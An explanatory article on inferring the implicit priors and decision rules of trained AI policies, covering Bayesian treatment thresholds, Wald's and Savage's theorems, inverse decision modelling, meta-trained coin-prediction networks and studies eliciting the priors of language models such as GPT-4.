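# Reading the implicit priors and decision rules of trained AI policies

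## What a prior and a decision rule are in a trained policy

In machine learning, a policy is a rule that maps what a system observes to what it does. Engineers can write such a rule by hand, but most of the interesting ones now come from training, in which an algorithm adjusts the weights of a neural network until its outputs score well. The trained network takes an input, such as a scan, a loan application or a frame of a video game, and outputs an action. Nobody writes down which possibilities the network treats as likely before it receives an input, or how heavily it weighs one kind of error against another. Anyone who has to predict its behaviour in an unfamiliar case, or explain a decision to the person it affects, would like to know both.

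Decision theory, the study of choice under uncertainty, describes a decision in terms of a prior, a utility function and a decision rule. A prior is the set of probabilities a decision-maker assigns before seeing the evidence in the case at hand. A utility function assigns each outcome a number for how good it is. A decision rule maps probabilities and utilities to an action. An implicit prior is one that nobody wrote down but that describes how a policy responds to evidence. It is hard to tell whether an observer can recover a policy's implicit prior and decision rule from its behaviour, even in a problem with one patient and one test.

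### One patient, one test

A policy has to decide whether to treat a patient for a disease. Before the test, the probability that the patient is sick is p, the prior. The test then returns a result, which has one probability of turning up if the patient is sick and another if the patient is healthy. These two probabilities are the likelihoods, and their ratio, L, measures how strongly the result points to disease. A result that turns up in 80% of sick patients and 20% of healthy ones has L = 4. Bayes's rule then gives the posterior, the probability after the evidence, most simply in the form of odds:

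posterior odds = L × p / (1 − p)

A result with L = 4 raises a prior of 10% (odds of 1 to 9) to a posterior of about 31% (odds of 4 to 9).

Now the costs. Let W be the cost of wrongly treating a healthy patient and M the cost of wrongly leaving a sick one untreated, each measured against the right action for that patient. If the posterior is q, treating costs (1 − q)W on average and not treating costs qM. Treatment is the better choice when qM is larger than (1 − q)W, that is, when the odds q/(1 − q) exceed W/M. The probability at which the two sides balance, W/(W + M), is the decision threshold. Putting Bayes's rule in place of the posterior odds and rearranging gives the rule in terms of the evidence alone:

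treat if L > (W/M) × (1 − p)/p

The prior and the costs affect the decision only through the right-hand side, which is a single number. For example, policy A might have a prior of 10% and count a missed case as nine times as bad as a needless treatment, while policy B has a prior of 50% and counts the two errors as equally bad.

| | Policy A | Policy B |
|---|---|---|
| Prior p | 10% | 50% |
| Cost ratio W/M | 1/9 | 1 |
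| Treats when L exceeds | 1 | 1 |
| Posterior at L = 4 | 31% | 80% |
| Treats when L exceeds, once costs are equal | 9 | 1 |
| Decision at L = 4, once costs are equal | no treatment | treatment |

The two policies act alike on every patient as long as the costs don't change. Any prior p produces the same actions if the cost ratio W/M equals p/(1 − p), for example a prior of 1% with a cost ratio of 1/99, or a prior of 90% with a cost ratio of 9.

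Then a hospital instructs both policies to count the two errors as equally bad, and a patient arrives with L = 4. Policy A now treats only when L is above 9, so it declines to treat this patient, while Policy B treats. An observer with a complete record of their past decisions could not have predicted which policy would treat. The policies would also differ in a clinic where half the patients are sick. If each policy kept its original costs, A should treat whenever L is above 1/9, while B's threshold would stay the same.

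All this assumes that A and B represent a probability and a cost separately and combine them by the formula. A trained network may have learned only "treat if L exceeds 1". We can't use the formula to predict how such a network would respond to new costs, because that depends on whether it ever had a use for cost information in training.

### Two meanings of "prior"

Researchers use the word for two different things, and mixing them up causes a good deal of trouble.

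In the patient example, the prior is a belief about the world held before a particular piece of evidence comes in. Levine's (2026) survey, *Math for AI Safety*, models an agent that acts over many steps. The agent has a model of which states of the world produce which observations and how its own actions change the state. At each step, its prior is its belief from the previous step, adjusted for the expected effect of its action. One step's posterior therefore supplies the next step's prior. Policy A goes from 10% to 31% on the first result with L = 4, and 31% is its prior for the next test. A second, independent result of the same strength raises it to 64%, which is enough for treatment even if treating wrongly and failing to treat are equally bad.

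The other meaning of "prior" applies to the learner, the training procedure that produced the policy. Many functions fit any finite set of training data, and a learner tends to settle on some of them rather than others. This tendency is its inductive bias, which people also call a prior because it can be thought of as a weighting over functions. Levine asks which algorithm training selects from the many that fit the training data. Suppose the hospital's training records contain no results with L between 0.5 and 2, and the doctors treated everyone above the gap and nobody below it. Cutoffs of 0.6, 1 and 1.9 all fit perfectly, so the records alone don't determine which one the network learns.

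Because the inductive bias concerns functions and the implicit prior concerns patients, one can change without the other. If a developer retrains the same network on records in which 50% of the patients are sick rather than 10%, the inductive bias stays the same, but the new policy will probably respond to evidence as if disease were more common. For a kind of patient who never appeared in training, however, the inductive bias largely determines the policy's implicit prior.

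### Why a policy with no stored prior can still have one

A network may behave exactly as if it held a prior probability p, even if its weights don't store that number. The oldest argument for this comes from Abraham Wald, who laid the foundations of sequential decision theory. His complete class theorems start from a weak requirement, that a policy be admissible, meaning that no other policy dominates it. One policy dominates another if it does at least as well whatever the truth is, and strictly better for at least one possible truth. *On Extended Admissible Procedures and their Nonstandard Bayes Risk* (Duanmu and Roy, 2016) gives the simplest case, in which there are finitely many possible states of the world and losses are finite. Every admissible policy is then a Bayes policy, meaning that it minimises expected loss under some prior.

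The proof is geometric, and the patient is enough to show it. Let the test have only two results, with a positive in 80% of the sick and 20% of the healthy. Plot each policy by its two error rates, the share of healthy patients it treats and the share of sick patients it misses:

- never treating sits at (0, 1);
- always treating sits at (1, 0);
- treating on a positive result sits at (0.2, 0.2);
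- treating on a negative result sits at (0.8, 0.8), worse on both counts than the policy before it.

Choosing between two policies with a weighted coin can reach any point on the straight line between them, so the reachable points fill a convex shape. The admissible policies lie along its lower-left edge. Each point on that edge has a straight line through it that keeps the whole shape on one side. The steepness of that line is the quantity from before, (W/M) × (1 − p)/p, so given W and M, one can solve for a prior p.

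For given losses, Wald's theorem guarantees that there is a prior for which the policy is best, but there may be more than one. Many lines fit at the corner (0.2, 0.2), each corresponding to a different prior. If a missed case and a needless treatment are equally bad, treating on a positive is the best policy for every prior from 20% to 80%. If a missed case is nine times as bad, the same policy is best for every prior from about 3% to about 31%.

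Duanmu and Roy point out that admissible policies also need not be Bayes when there are infinitely many possible states, as when the unknown state can be any number on a line. In their example, estimating the mean of a normal distribution, the sample mean is admissible, but no prior makes it the Bayes estimate. It is only the limit of Bayes estimates as the prior grows wider without bound. In several dimensions, a limit of Bayes policies can even be inadmissible. Duanmu and Roy prove that the match between admissible and Bayes policies returns in a weaker form if the set of states is compact (on a line, closed and bounded) and each policy's expected loss varies continuously with the state. The Bayes policies are then exactly those that no other policy beats by a fixed margin in every state. Without these conditions, they restore the link only by allowing infinitesimal numbers into the theory.

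Admissibility itself is the more problematic condition for a trained network, because ordinary training does not guarantee it. A network that learned to treat patients who test negative and send home those who test positive would still be a function from observations to actions, but no prior that allows for both sick and healthy patients would make it a Bayes policy.

In *Foundations of Statistics* (1954), Leonard Savage started from a ranking of acts instead of a given loss function. An act lists what happens in each possible state of the world. *A summary of Savage's foundations for probability* explains that his axioms ground probability and utility at the same time. The ranking must cover every pair of acts and contain no cycles. Some of the other axioms concern constant acts, which have the same consequence in every state. According to *Context-dependent Utilities*, the preference between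 two constant acts must not depend on which event one supposes to have happened, and at least two constant acts must differ in value. Wikiwand's *Savage's subjective expected utility model* also includes a continuity condition on events and an axiom for infinitely many consequences. A ranking that satisfies all the axioms determines exactly one probability measure, and a utility function up to the choice of zero point and unit.

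That uniqueness is consistent with policies A and B behaving identically with different priors, because their behaviour reveals far less than the ranking Savage required. Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025) note in *General agents contain world models* that his theorem needs a preference order over all actions, whereas a policy reveals only its top-ranked action. A fuller ranking would distinguish A from B. For example, before the test, each could be offered a choice between a prize if the patient is sick and the same prize if a fair die lands on six. The policy with a 10% prior would bet on the die, and the one with a 50% prior would bet on the patient. Treatment decisions at fixed costs never present this choice, however many are observed.

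A second gap concerns the constant acts. A choice depends on each state's probability multiplied by what is at stake in that state. For A the products are 0.1 × 9 for a missed case and 0.9 × 1 for a needless treatment, which are equal; for B both products are 0.5 × 1. If a state's probability is reduced and its stakes are raised to match, every choice stays the same. Savage ruled this out by assuming that some consequences are worth the same in every state, but somebody has to say which ones. *State-Dependent Utilities* shows the problem with two currencies. To illustrate with simple numbers, suppose a pound will be worth one dollar if it rains and two dollars if it stays dry, and someone is indifferent between a pound if it rains and a pound if it stays dry. If pounds have constant value, her probability of rain is 1/2. If dollars do instead, she is indifferent between one dollar if it rains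 and two if it stays dry, so her probability of rain is 2/3. Savage came across a case in which two seemingly equivalent sets of preferences led to different pairs of probability and utility. *State-Dependent Utilities* traces that case to the same cause. It also proves that a unique answer can be recovered with no prize of constant value, but the method requires asking about a hypothetical kind of act.

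### "Acts as if" and "contains"

Wald and Savage dealt with finished policies and rankings, while Vanessa Kosoy, an AI alignment researcher, has made a related claim about learners. A reinforcement learner improves its policy by trial and error from a reward signal. Its regret is the gap between its score and the best possible score, and its Bayesian regret is that gap averaged over environments drawn from a prior. Kosoy holds that any reasonable reinforcement learner must have Bayesian regret that vanishes in the limit, relative to some natural prior. She includes current deep neural networks in this claim, but grants that nobody can yet describe the right prior for them or how fast their regret shrinks.

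The word "natural" keeps this claim from being nearly empty, since for almost any behaviour one can invent a prior that puts all its probability on a world where that behaviour is ideal. The claim is substantive but has yet to be established for deep networks, although there are some leads, such as theorems about which functions shallow networks can learn. Even if such a prior exists, it is of little help in predicting what a particular policy will do next if nobody can write it down.

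All three also face the objection that a policy can act as if it had a prior without containing one. Deep Q-learning, a standard method, trains a network to estimate how much reward each action will bring, and nothing in the method looks like a list of hypotheses with probabilities. *Qualitative grounds of quantitative probability* makes the same point about theorems like Savage's, which yield a unique probability function but do not guarantee that it measures the agent's confidence. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Decision Theory* concedes that some other formula might fit the psychology of an agent who satisfies all of Savage's axioms, though it holds that inference to the best explanation favours the reading in terms of belief and desire. That inference seems weaker for a network than for a person, whose beliefs we have other grounds for positing. Richens and colleagues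 note that one may be able to assign a world model and a utility function even to a policy that picks its actions at random, though it would be absurd to conclude that the policy had learned anything about the world.

As long as costs and patients stay the same, an as-if description predicts a policy's decisions as well as a true account of its workings would. But predicting that policy A will move its cutoff from 1 to 9 when the costs become equal assumes that something in A keeps the prior and the costs separate, so that one can change without the other. A description that merely fits past choices doesn't justify that assumption.

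### Two of three

Richens and colleagues describe a three-way relation between goal, world model and policy, in which any two give the third under suitable assumptions. Planning derives a policy from a world model and a goal. Inverse reinforcement learning infers the goal from a policy and a world model. Richens and colleagues add the remaining case, deriving the world model from a policy and its goals.

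An observer who watches a policy long enough learns its cutoff T, but the equation T = (W/M) × (1 − p)/p has two unknowns, the cost ratio W/M and the prior p. The observer must know one to work out the other. Levine describes an experiment in which the utilities are known. An agent chooses between two treatments, and a hidden variable determines which one works. The experimenter gradually raises the probability of that variable and notes where the agent switches treatments. The two treatments must have equal expected utility at that point, so the experimenter can solve for the agent's implicit estimates of how well they work. Levine writes that, without further assumptions, behaviour alone cannot reveal both an agent's goal and its world model, even in principle, because many pairings of the two produce the same behaviour.

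The patient example has a third unknown, which is whether the policy interprets the test correctly. So far we have assumed it does. A policy that overrates the test will also treat patients on weak results, and an outsider could attribute that to a high prior or a heavy weight on avoiding missed cases.

In *Inverse Decision Modeling*, Jarrett, Hüyük and van der Schaar (2021) built a framework for choosing openly which unknowns to assume. They split the parameters behind a decision-maker's behaviour into two groups. The investigator fixes the normative parameters, such as the costs a doctor ought to weigh, and a fitting procedure infers the descriptive ones, such as how far the doctor overreacts to test results. They acknowledge that an investigator who assumes nothing can learn nothing useful from behaviour. They present the fitted values as an "as-if" interpretation and don't claim to describe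 how a clinician actually thinks.

Their simulated clinic shows how the choice of assumptions can hide the source of a bias. Half of the patients are sick, and a test is right 70% of the time. Each test deducts 1 point, a correct diagnosis earns 10, and an incorrect one loses 36. At each step the simulated doctor can order another test or stop and declare a diagnosis. An unbiased doctor declares disease after three positive tests in a row, when the probability of disease is about 93%, taking the 70% at face value. One biased doctor overreacts to the evidence, while another reads it correctly but requires less of it. Both tend to stop after two positives, at a probability of about 84%, so they look much the same from outside.

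Jarrett and colleagues first ran standard inverse reinforcement learning on both doctors, which assumes that a doctor is perfectly rational and lets only the rewards and penalties vary. The estimated ratio of the reward for an incorrect diagnosis to the reward for a correct one was −2.70 for one doctor and −2.60 for the other, with margins of about 0.3 on each. The true ratio was −3.60, so the method made both doctors seem less concerned about being wrong, although they had the same stake in being right as everyone else. The researchers then fixed the rewards and penalties at their true values and inferred the doctors' biases instead, and this fit distinguished the two doctors.

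The method did succeed, but under favorable conditions. The simulated doctors were built from the same family of models that the method fits, and the researchers knew the costs because they had set them. Neither condition holds for human clinicians. When Jarrett and colleagues used records of 1,737 patients from a study of Alzheimer's disease to examine decisions about whether to order an MRI scan, they had to assume the cost of a scan and the value of a confident diagnosis. Under those assumptions, clinicians appeared much less optimistic about what their tests could show for patients over 75 than for all patients. If the researchers had assumed a more expensive scan, the same records would probably have yielded a different degree of optimism.

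## Recovering a prior from predictions: coin-flip agents and GPT-4

The two policies in the patient example were hard to tell apart because each decision showed only which side of a cutoff the evidence fell on. A policy that outputs a probability reveals much more. If the experimenter also drew the training cases from a known distribution, she knows which prior the policy should have and can check whether it does. Small networks that predict coin flips meet both conditions.

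### A network trained on many coins

A recurrent network carries an internal state from one step to the next, so its output can depend on all the inputs it has received so far. In memory-based meta-learning, a developer trains such a network on many short tasks drawn from one distribution. Suppose each task is a coin with its own probability of heads, θ. In each episode, the computer draws θ at random, hides it from the network and flips the coin 20 times. Before each flip, the network outputs a probability of heads, p. The penalty is −log p if the coin lands heads and −log(1 − p) if it lands tails. Training adjusts the weights to lower the average penalty, known as the log loss. After training, the weights stay fixed, so the network can adapt to a new coin only through its internal state.

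Minimising the log loss pushes the network towards Bayesian prediction. Among the training episodes that began with a head, some share q had heads on the second flip too. The network received the same input in all of these episodes, so it gave the same p in each, and its average penalty was −q log p − (1 − q) log(1 − p), which is smallest when p = q. Bayes's rule also gives q as the probability of a second head after a first one, if the prior is the distribution of θ used in training. The same argument applies to every other sequence of flips. A network with the lowest possible loss therefore predicts exactly as a Bayesian with that prior would, though nobody programmed the prior or Bayes's rule into it.

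Pedro Ortega and colleagues worked out the general theory in 2019, in *Meta-learning of sequential strategies*. One of its claims, as summarised by Mikulik, Delétang and colleagues in *Meta-trained agents implement Bayes-optimal agents* (2020), is that training builds a state machine in the network's memory that tracks the facts about the past that matter for the task. For coin flips, these are the numbers of heads and tails.

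### Working back from predictions to a prior

A Beta distribution is a convenient prior for θ. Its two parameters, α and β, work like counts of heads and tails from before the first flip. Each head adds 1 to α, and each tail adds 1 to β. The Bayesian probability that the next flip is heads is α/(α + β). Beta(1,1) treats all values of θ as equally likely, while Beta(1/2,1/2) favours coins that nearly always land the same way. Beta(1,5) favours coins that mostly land tails.

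| Prior | Prediction before any flip | After one head | After ten heads |
|---|---|---|---|
| Beta(1,1) | 1/2 | 2/3 | 11/12 |
| Beta(1/2,1/2) | 1/2 | 3/4 | 21/22 |
| Beta(1,5) | 1/6 | 2/7 | 11/16 |

An observer can work backwards from the network's predictions to its prior. If the network predicts m before any flip and m′ after one head, then α + β = (1 − m′)/(m′ − m), and α is m times that sum. If the prediction goes from 1/2 to 2/3, the sum is 2 and the prior is Beta(1,1). If it goes from 1/2 to 3/4, the sum is 1 and the prior is Beta(1/2,1/2).

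Two predictions are enough to recover the prior only if it is a Beta distribution. Suppose the network trained on two equally common kinds of coin, one landing heads 21% of the time and the other 79%. Its best predictions would be 1/2 at the start, 2/3 after one head and 3/4 after two, which match those from a Beta(1,1) prior to within rounding. The predictions first differ noticeably after three heads, when the two-coin network predicts about 78% and the Beta(1,1) network predicts 80%. After ten heads, they predict 79% and 92%. Each further flip determines one more moment of the prior (the average of θ, of θ², of θ³ and so on), so 20 flips describe the prior well but not completely.

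This still leaves much less ambiguity than the treatment decisions did, because the log loss fixes how errors are penalized. But the prior can be confused with the way the network counts evidence. A network with a flat Beta(1,1) prior that counted every flip twice would predict (1 + 2)/(2 + 2) = 3/4 after one head. On every possible sequence, it would match a network that counted correctly and had a Beta(1/2,1/2) prior, because doubling the flips has the same effect on the prediction as halving α and β. An observer could not tell the two apart, as with the two biased doctors in the simulated clinic. The experimenter has to assume that the network counts correctly, or know from its training which prior to expect.

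### Comparing trained networks with exact Bayesians

Mikulik and colleagues, then at DeepMind, tested the theory on 14 tasks for which they could compute the exact Bayesian answer. Ten were prediction tasks. Three used coins with the priors in the table above, and the rest used three-sided dice, waiting times or normally distributed numbers. The other four were bandit problems, in which a player repeatedly chooses between two slot machines with unknown payouts and must decide when to try the less familiar machine and when to stick with the one that has paid well. Every episode lasted 20 steps. The researchers trained ten networks per task, for 10 million steps on the prediction tasks and 100 million on the bandits, and evaluated them on 500 episodes.

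Mikulik and colleagues first compared the networks' behaviour with that of exact Bayesian predictors. On the prediction tasks, they gave both the same observations and measured the KL divergence between their predictions, which is zero when two probability distributions are identical. By this measure, they found the trained networks virtually indistinguishable from the Bayesian predictors. The ten networks trained on each task made different predictions early in training and then converged on the same ones. In the episodes the researchers plotted, the networks continued to match the Bayesian predictors for 30 steps, although their training episodes had only 20.

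They compared total reward on the bandits, since several policies can be equally good there. The networks again did about as well as the exact solution. But equal reward is weaker evidence about a prior than equal predictions, because agents with different priors can earn the same reward, as policies A and B would.

The second comparison was of internal states, and it bears on whether a network contains a Bayesian calculation or only acts as if it did. In computer science, one machine simulates another if the second machine's states can be consistently translated into the first's, so that both move through matching states and give the same outputs. Mikulik and colleagues trained a small network to translate the recurrent network's state into the Bayesian's tally, then computed the Bayesian's output from the translated state. This output was almost the same as the recurrent network's own in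 both kinds of task.

Translation in the opposite direction, from the Bayesian tally to the network's state, was less accurate. Heads-tails-heads and tails-heads-heads give an exact Bayesian the same tally of two heads and one tail, but they may leave a recurrent network in different states, because training does not force it to discard the order. A translator given only the tally cannot determine which state to produce. Mikulik and colleagues suspect that this explains the failures, and the explanation does not weaken the claim that the network's state contains the tally.

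However, even untrained networks can have states that match the Bayesian's. On the bandits, networks with random weights often matched about as well as trained ones did. Mikulik and colleagues attribute this to the known tendency of large random networks to send each history to its own distinct state, which lets a translator recover the tally. The researchers also compressed each network's state to as many dimensions as the Bayesian's tally needs, which kept 88% to 97% of the variation after training and 93% to 98% before it. The evidence that training produced a Bayesian calculation therefore comes from the outputs, which matched only after training.

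### Where the match breaks down

Mikulik and colleagues say their result depends on two conditions, that the network is capable of the optimal policy and that training reaches it. They broke the first condition by replacing the recurrent memory with a fixed window of recent observations. Short windows hurt performance badly. Lengthening the window to cover the whole episode almost restored performance on the dice and on one of the tasks with normally distributed numbers, but on other tasks it levelled off short of that.

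A network that satisfies both conditions is still Bayesian only relative to its training tasks. Suppose the two-coin network from above is shown a fair coin, and 52 of the first 100 flips are heads. It will predict heads with a probability of 79%, whereas a network with a Beta(1,1) prior would predict 52%. The two-coin network has applied Bayes's rule correctly, because if the only possible coins land heads 21% or 79% of the time, four more heads than tails is strong evidence for the second. The variety of training tasks is thus part of the prior, and a developer who trains on too few kinds of task has ruled out the rest, perhaps without noticing. The theory also doesn't cover sequences that never came up in training, since errors on them don't affect the training loss. Predictions on those sequences depend on the learner's inductive bias.

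Grau-Moya, Delétang and colleagues (2022) address the second problem in *Beyond Bayes-optimality*. They point out that a Bayes-optimal agent treats a new situation as if it knew the probabilities. They illustrate this with a choice between two boxes of marbles. The marbles in the left box have known payoffs that average zero, while the right box contains some marbles of a colour whose payoff is unknown. An agent that gives −1, 0 and +1 equal probability for that colour is indifferent between the boxes. An ambiguity-averse agent holds several priors at once and judges each box by the least favourable prior, so it takes the left.

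No single prior can reproduce ambiguity aversion. An ambiguity-averse agent avoids an unfamiliar box both before and after the payoffs of the good and bad colours are swapped. If it avoided the box because its prior made bad marbles too likely there, it would choose the box after the swap. Grau-Moya and colleagues trained agents to be ambiguity-averse by letting them see the outputs of an ensemble of networks, whose members tend to disagree in unfamiliar situations. An observer who fits one prior to such an agent will infer different priors from different choices.

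*Bayesian Fine-tuning Yields Language Models that are as Bayesian as their Beliefs* (Tsvilodub, Waldis and colleagues, 2026) compares two copies of Gemma 2, an open model with 9 billion parameters, that were trained on different signals in a flight recommendation task. In each of five rounds, the model recommends one of three flights and is then told which one the user preferred. It isn't told how much the user cares about departure time, duration, stops and price. One copy was trained to imitate the predictions of an optimal Bayesian, an approach described in *Teaching LLMs to reason like Bayesians* (van Steenkiste and Linzen, 2026). The other was trained to predict the user's actual choices.

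The copy trained on actual outcomes agreed with the ideal Bayesian's recommendation 69% of the time, compared with 84% for the imitator and about a third for the original model. By the coin argument, training on outcomes should be enough. Some of the gap may reflect a difference in targets, because the flight most likely to be the user's favourite isn't always the one with the highest expected value. But the coin argument applies to a network that has reached the lowest possible loss, and a language model may be nowhere near that after limited further training.

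Tsvilodub and colleagues then looked for the prior inside the models by fitting linear probes, simple formulas that estimate a quantity from a network's internal activations. The probes were fitted to recover the ideal belief about the user before and after the last round, and the beliefs became readable in layers 15 to 25 of 42. For the imitator, the KL divergence between the recovered and ideal beliefs was 0.25 before the round and 0.35 after it; for the copy trained on outcomes, it was 0.40 and 0.45. Inserting a chosen prior into these layers also shifted the imitator's recommendations to some extent. However, the models' choices were not closer to the Bayesian ones in cases where a probe recovered the belief more accurately, so a prior decoded from a network may not be the one that determines its output.

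### Chains of GPT-4 predictions

Nobody can compute the correct prior for GPT-4, the language model OpenAI released in 2023, because it was trained on a vast body of text rather than a distribution over coins. But a language model, like the coin network, can adapt while its weights stay fixed. It does so using examples in its prompt, which researchers call in-context learning. Sang Michael Xie and colleagues proposed in 2021 that this is implicit Bayesian inference about a hidden concept behind the text. On that view, GPT-4 works like the coin network on a much larger scale, and its answers should also reflect a prior.

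Zhu and Griffiths (2024), in *Eliciting the Priors of Large Language Models using Iterated In-Context Learning*, used this idea to extract priors with a method that psychologists had developed for people. To find GPT-4's prior for how long men live, they gave it the current age of a randomly encountered man and asked it to predict his lifespan. If it answered 80, for example, the computer picked a new age at random between 1 and 80 and asked again with that age. Repeating this produced a chain in which each answer set the range for the age in the next question.

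The chain settles on the prior if the Bayesian draws each answer at random from the posterior. Call the answer h and the evidence d, and suppose that h follows the prior, p(h), at some round. The computer draws d from p(d|h), so each pair of h and d occurs with the probability the Bayesian assigns to it. Drawing the next answer from the posterior, p(h|d), preserves these probabilities, so that answer also follows the prior. Once the answers follow the prior, they continue to do so, and under mild conditions a chain approaches the prior from any starting point. Statisticians call this procedure Gibbs sampling.

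We can calculate how quickly this happens for a coin. With a Beta(1,1) prior and ten flips per round, the expected answer in each round is 10/12 as far from 1/2 as the previous answer, so chains that start at 0.7 average about 0.52 after 12 rounds.

The answer must be a draw from the posterior, not a best guess. If the Bayesian always reported the posterior mean, the chain would settle into a distribution with a variance of 0.046, while the true prior is flat and has a variance of 0.083. An observer would wrongly infer a prior like Beta(2.2,2.2), which favours roughly fair coins. To get draws, Zhu and Griffiths set GPT-4's temperature, which controls how random its answers are, to 1. It is an assumption that the resulting variation matches a posterior.

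They ran 100 chains of 12 rounds. First they applied the method to nine quantities for which other researchers had already used it on people:

- the strength of causes that produce an effect and of causes that prevent one;
- the proportion of heads for a coin;
- six everyday quantities, namely male lifespans, film revenues, the length of poems, the reigns of pharaohs, film running times and cake baking times.

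For the causal questions, GPT-4 saw how many of 16 DNA fragments in an imaginary laboratory had switched on without a protein and how many of 16 had switched on with it. GPT-4 then estimated how many of 100 fragments would switch on in each condition, and its estimates were used to generate the next set of results. The chains for productive causes stabilised by the seventh round and those for preventive causes by the eighth.

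In their best check, Zhu and Griffiths collected new causal judgments from GPT-4, with different numbers of fragments, and tried to predict them with Bayesian models that differed only in the prior. One model used the prior recovered from the chains, another used a uniform prior, and the third used a "sparse and strong" prior, which favours a few powerful causes and was taken from research on people.

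| | Uniform prior | Sparse and strong prior | Recovered prior |
|---|---|---|---|
| Productive causes: correlation with GPT-4's judgments | 0.85 | 0.79 | 0.86 |
| Productive causes: typical error | 0.21 | 0.25 | 0.19 |
| Preventive causes: correlation with GPT-4's judgments | 0.72 | 0.68 | 0.79 |
| Preventive causes: typical error | 0.26 | 0.29 | 0.27 |

The recovered prior does best on three of the four measures, but its margin over a uniform prior is small except in the correlation for preventive causes. Most of the agreement must come from the data in the prompt, which all three models use in the same way. The results support the claim that the recovered prior improves predictions a little, which is weaker than Zhu and Griffiths' conclusion that they recovered GPT-4's implicit prior.

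The coin result is more doubtful. GPT-4 was shown the outcomes of ten flips and asked to imagine another 100 throws of the same coin. Over successive rounds, most of its answers ended up close to 0 or 1. Zhu and Griffiths read this as a U-shaped prior like the one found in people. But a model that simply repeated the fraction of heads it had just seen would produce similar results. Some round would eventually show ten heads or ten tails by chance, and the chain would then stay at 1 or 0. More than half of such chains would be stuck by the twelfth round. Repeating the fraction is the limit of ever more U-shaped priors, so the label isn't exactly wrong in the as-if sense. Still, it would be odd to conclude that training had led GPT-4 to expect coins that almost always land on the same side. Zhu and Griffiths did not test this prior on new judgments, because they thought it had too little influence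 on estimates of proportions.

For the everyday quantities, GPT-4's most common answers matched people's, though the full distributions sometimes differed. People overestimate how long pharaohs reigned, apparently because they apply modern lifespans to ancient Egypt, but GPT-4's answers were more appropriate. These comparisons, like the causal ones, were made by eye because the human data were available only as published figures.

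Zhu and Griffiths also used the chains to obtain dates for three future events. The medians were 2042 for superhuman AI, 2045 for zero carbon emissions and 2050 for a colony on Mars. For each event, they told GPT-4 when an earlier stage, such as human-level AI, would be complete and asked when the event itself would happen. They then drew the next date for the earlier stage uniformly between 2024 and GPT-4's answer.

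Here the method assumes that the model treats the evidence as coming from the same process the experimenter uses to generate it. A uniform draw makes sense for the age of a man met at random, but there is no similar reason to think human-level AI is equally likely to arrive in any year before superhuman AI. If a model had no prior over the date of superhuman AI and just added nine or ten years to whatever date it received for human-level AI, its chain would also have a median of about 2042. The figure might therefore reflect a prior over the date, or a prior over the gap combined with the experimenters' choice of 2024.

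### Is in-context learning Bayesian?

Zhu and Griffiths name the Bayesian assumption as the key limitation of their method, and later work has tested it in several ways, one of which doesn't require knowing the prior. After one head, a Bayesian with a Beta(1,1) prior predicts heads with a probability of 2/3. The next prediction will be 3/4 if heads comes up and 1/2 if tails does, so its expected value is 2/3 × 3/4 + 1/3 × 1/2 = 2/3, the same as the current prediction. This equality is the martingale property, and it holds for any prior when the order of the data carries no information. *From Drift to Coherence* (2026) reports that Fabian Falck and colleagues tested language models on simple synthetic data in 2024 and found that they violated this property.

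Order affects language models in other ways too. *From Prompts to Posteriors* (Filbry, Melo and Gal, 2026) cites evidence that models weigh examples by their position in the prompt, and a 2026 result that models are Bayesian only on average over the possible orderings. Mikulik's networks could keep the order of flips in their internal state and still predict almost exactly as a Bayesian would. But if a language model's answer itself changes with the order, an observer may recover different priors from different orderings.

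These violations need not be large in practice. In *Enough Coin Flips Can Make LLMs Act Bayesian*, Gupta, Corona and colleagues gave language models sequences of flips from biased coins, a near repeat of the DeepMind experiment on models not trained for it. The models often started with biased priors but then broadly followed Bayes's rule, and their errors came mainly from the priors. Evidence in the prompt also outweighed an explicit instruction about the coin's bias, which makes it harder to set a model's prior by stating it.

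*AutoDiscovery* (2025) describes one case in which experimental data completely overrode a model's strong prior about a scientific hypothesis. Combining the prior with the data by Bayes's rule gave a probability of 0.74, but the model reported 0.51, as if it had started with no prior.

Another way to test consistency is to ask a model for its prior, likelihoods and posterior, then compare that posterior with the one calculated from the prior and likelihoods using Bayes's rule. *Large Language Models Exhibit Human-Like Bayesian Hypocrisy* (2026) reports that two models' stated posteriors were close to the calculated ones, roughly as people's are. However, the order of the questions changed the models' stated posteriors more than it changed people's.

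Chen, Jörke and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs are not (consistently) Bayesian*, compared several ways of getting a model to take in evidence. Their information processing gap measures how far an update departs from Bayes's rule. Filbry and colleagues describe the standard of comparison as the product of the model's own stated prior and likelihoods over four fixed hypotheses. Some methods led to nearly Bayesian updates, while others led to updates that seemed to follow a learned heuristic. The heuristic updates often did better on the task than the exact Bayesian calculation.

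If a model's stated prior and likelihoods were accurate, no heuristic could beat Bayes's rule on average, so Chen and colleagues infer from this result that the models' probabilistic picture of the world is wrong. A model can therefore give good answers that don't follow from its stated prior. An observer who predicts those answers by applying Bayes's rule to that prior will then get both the answers and their quality wrong.

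Larger models may update their beliefs more consistently with Bayes's rule, but the evidence depends on the measure. *Are LLM Belief Updates Consistent with Bayes' Theorem?* (Imran, Kendiukhov and colleagues, 2025) reports results suggesting that they do, but an earlier version of the paper (2025), which used a different metric, concluded that larger models were less coherent. *Why Do LLMs Struggle in Strategic Play?* (2026) applied the newer version's metric to models playing games against opponents. In early rounds, beliefs decoded from inside the models followed Bayes's rule more closely than the beliefs the models stated. Both got worse as play went on, and by the tenth round of the simpler games, the score for the internal beliefs had fallen to less than half its initial value.

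More recent systems can calculate much better. Filbry and colleagues tested models with and without step-by-step reasoning and the ability to run code. One test used an invented world of fictional proteins, so nothing in the training data could help. Without reasoning, the models generally violated Bayes's rule. With reasoning, they computed exact posteriors and stayed consistent over more than ten observations, and with code they closely approximated posteriors that have no exact formula. However, the researchers supplied the prior, because a posterior can be correct only relative to one. The tests therefore show that a current model can apply Bayes's rule to a given prior, but not which prior it would use when none is given.

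Capstick, Krishnan and Barnaghi (2025) investigated that question in *AutoElicit*. They asked language models for priors on the weights of a linear model, which predicts a medical outcome by multiplying each of a patient's features by a weight and adding the results. For each weight, the language model gave a mean and a standard deviation. The researchers repeated the request with 100 different wordings and combined the answers into one prior.

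They then estimated the prior that GPT-3.5-turbo, an older OpenAI model, uses when it makes the predictions itself. They told it to act as a linear model, gave it invented patients without any example outcomes, and calculated the weights that best fit its predictions. Repeating this many times produced a distribution of weights, the in-context prior. They compared this with the elicited prior using the energy statistic, which is 0 when two distributions are equal and cannot exceed 1. The statistic was 0.15 for thyroid disease, 0.18 for heart disease, 0.31 for breast cancer, 0.38 for diabetes and 0.39 for urinary tract infections.

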